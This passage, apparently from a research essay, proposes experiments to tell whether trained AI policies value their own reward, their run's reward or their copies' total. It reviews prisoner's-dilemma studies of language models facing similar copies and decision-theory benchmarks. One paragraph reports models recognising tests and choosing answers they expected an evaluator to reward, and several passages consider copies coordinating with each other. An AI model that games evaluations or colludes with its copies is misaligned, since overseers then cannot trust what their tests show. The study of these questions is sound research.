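Suppose a policy has two copies, and a copy can gain 1 for itself by taking 3 from the other. If both receive this offer and accept, each gets −2. A copy that values only its own reward may therefore decline, because it expects the other to make the same choice it does. So the experimenter also needs a version in which only one copy receives the offer and knows that the other does not.

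| What the instance pursues | Only one copy gets the offer | Both copies get the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward, with causal reasoning | Accept | Accept |
| Its own reward, with evidential reasoning | Accept | Decline |
| The copies' total reward | Decline | Decline |

Another source of ambiguity disappears when an instance is told which intersection it is at. Suppose the driver learns that he is at the first intersection, where exiting gives this instance a reward of 1. The instance at the second intersection will receive 4 for exiting or 1 for continuing, and it continues with probability 2/3. Continuing from the first intersection therefore gives the run an expected reward of 2 but gives the present instance nothing, so the instance will continue if it values the run's reward and exit if it values only its own.

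Once the driver knows his location, only one decision point fits what he observes. Thirding and double halving then agree, as do causal and evidential deviations within the information set, so the remaining difference comes from whose reward he values. But a policy trained without knowing its location may ignore that information and still continue two thirds of the time. That would suggest a learned habit and wouldn't support either hypothesis about what the policy values.

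A third test is to let an agent continue after it learns that its run's reward is fixed, while some useful work remains. An agent that pursues only this run's reward has no reason to do the work, while one that values the task does. An agent that values later copies' rewards might leave them helpful notes. With the score-function gradient, a reward that is already fixed contributes nothing on average to the update for later decisions. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on what the agent does at this stage, so its behaviour there shows how its training generalised.

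All three tests become unreliable if a model recognises them. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models treated a conflict between users and a grader as a trap and sided with the users because they expected an evaluator to reward that. Partly for this reason, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. *From personas to intentions* similarly criticises most studies of AI personas for describing behaviour without seeking evidence that could distinguish between possible motives.

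The team experiment by Jha and colleagues comes closest to the first test. Agents trained on a pooled reward sent each other numbers, while many agents trained on their own rewards eventually stopped sending them. The choice of credited reward can therefore change whose reward the behaviour raises, but the experiment doesn't show what the agents pursued. Those that sent numbers might have valued the team's success, their own score or sending numbers itself.

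### Playing against a similar model

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested the case where both copies face the same choice. They had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

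Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at high similarity, with the change complete somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and never cooperated at higher similarity. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Each of these rates comes from only 10 answers.

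The researchers also used another language model to classify the reasons the players wrote for their choices. Maximising one's own payoff was an important reason for every model at every level of similarity. As similarity rose, the models argued more often that similar players would choose alike, in up to 96% of cases, but they rarely mentioned the players' joint welfare. Their stated reasoning therefore fits a player that values its own payoff and reasons evidentially. Someone who saw only the cooperation might have concluded that the models were trying to benefit their copies.

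To describe this reasoning, Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium in which each player considers only its own payoff but expects that, if it changes strategy, the other will make the same change with probability b. At b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 it is the best strategy that all players can share. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the previous section, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 through its own action and expects to gain 2b through the other's, so cooperation is stable when b is at least ½.

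A more basic limitation of the experiment as a test of what training produced is that the models received no training reward for earning the payoffs, which were numbers in a prompt. Their answers therefore show how they handle a described game. Some models also seemed to respond to the mere mention of similarity. Three cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and in later tests the Gemini and Claude models responded to scores that were random noise.

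### Answers to decision-theory questions

Researchers have also asked language models directly about Newcomb's problem. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models that scored higher on decision-theory questions and general ability tests were more likely to recommend one-boxing. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found a similar trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, with more capable models showing attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

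The questions now form DTBench, a benchmark created by researchers at Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and test whether a model can reason about such problems. Another 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to one-box. A model can do well on the first kind by working out what each theory recommends, without favouring any.

Even the attitude questions can mislead. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's documentation, gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a training program will produce an agent whose behaviour is closer to causal than to evidential decision theory. Opus 4.7 said no all four times it was asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. This counts as the causal answer, but someone who prefers evidential decision theory could also think there is no duty to warn.

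The title of another post, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, summarises the answers of models from early 2026. "Smoking" means that they choose to smoke in a problem where a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, and evidential decision theory, on its usual reading, recommends abstaining. One-boxing is the evidential answer to Newcomb's problem, so the models don't follow either theory consistently. Their belief rule, thirding, doesn't determine whether they would choose the driver's best plan, because it leads to that plan only when paired with causal deviations.

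These answers are evidence about models' stated reasoning. A model may have learned to recommend one-boxing from texts about Newcomb's problem, and training on Newcomb-like rewards could still lead it to two-box, as it does with REINFORCE. Even if we knew that a model acted on evidential decision theory, we wouldn't know whose reward it valued.
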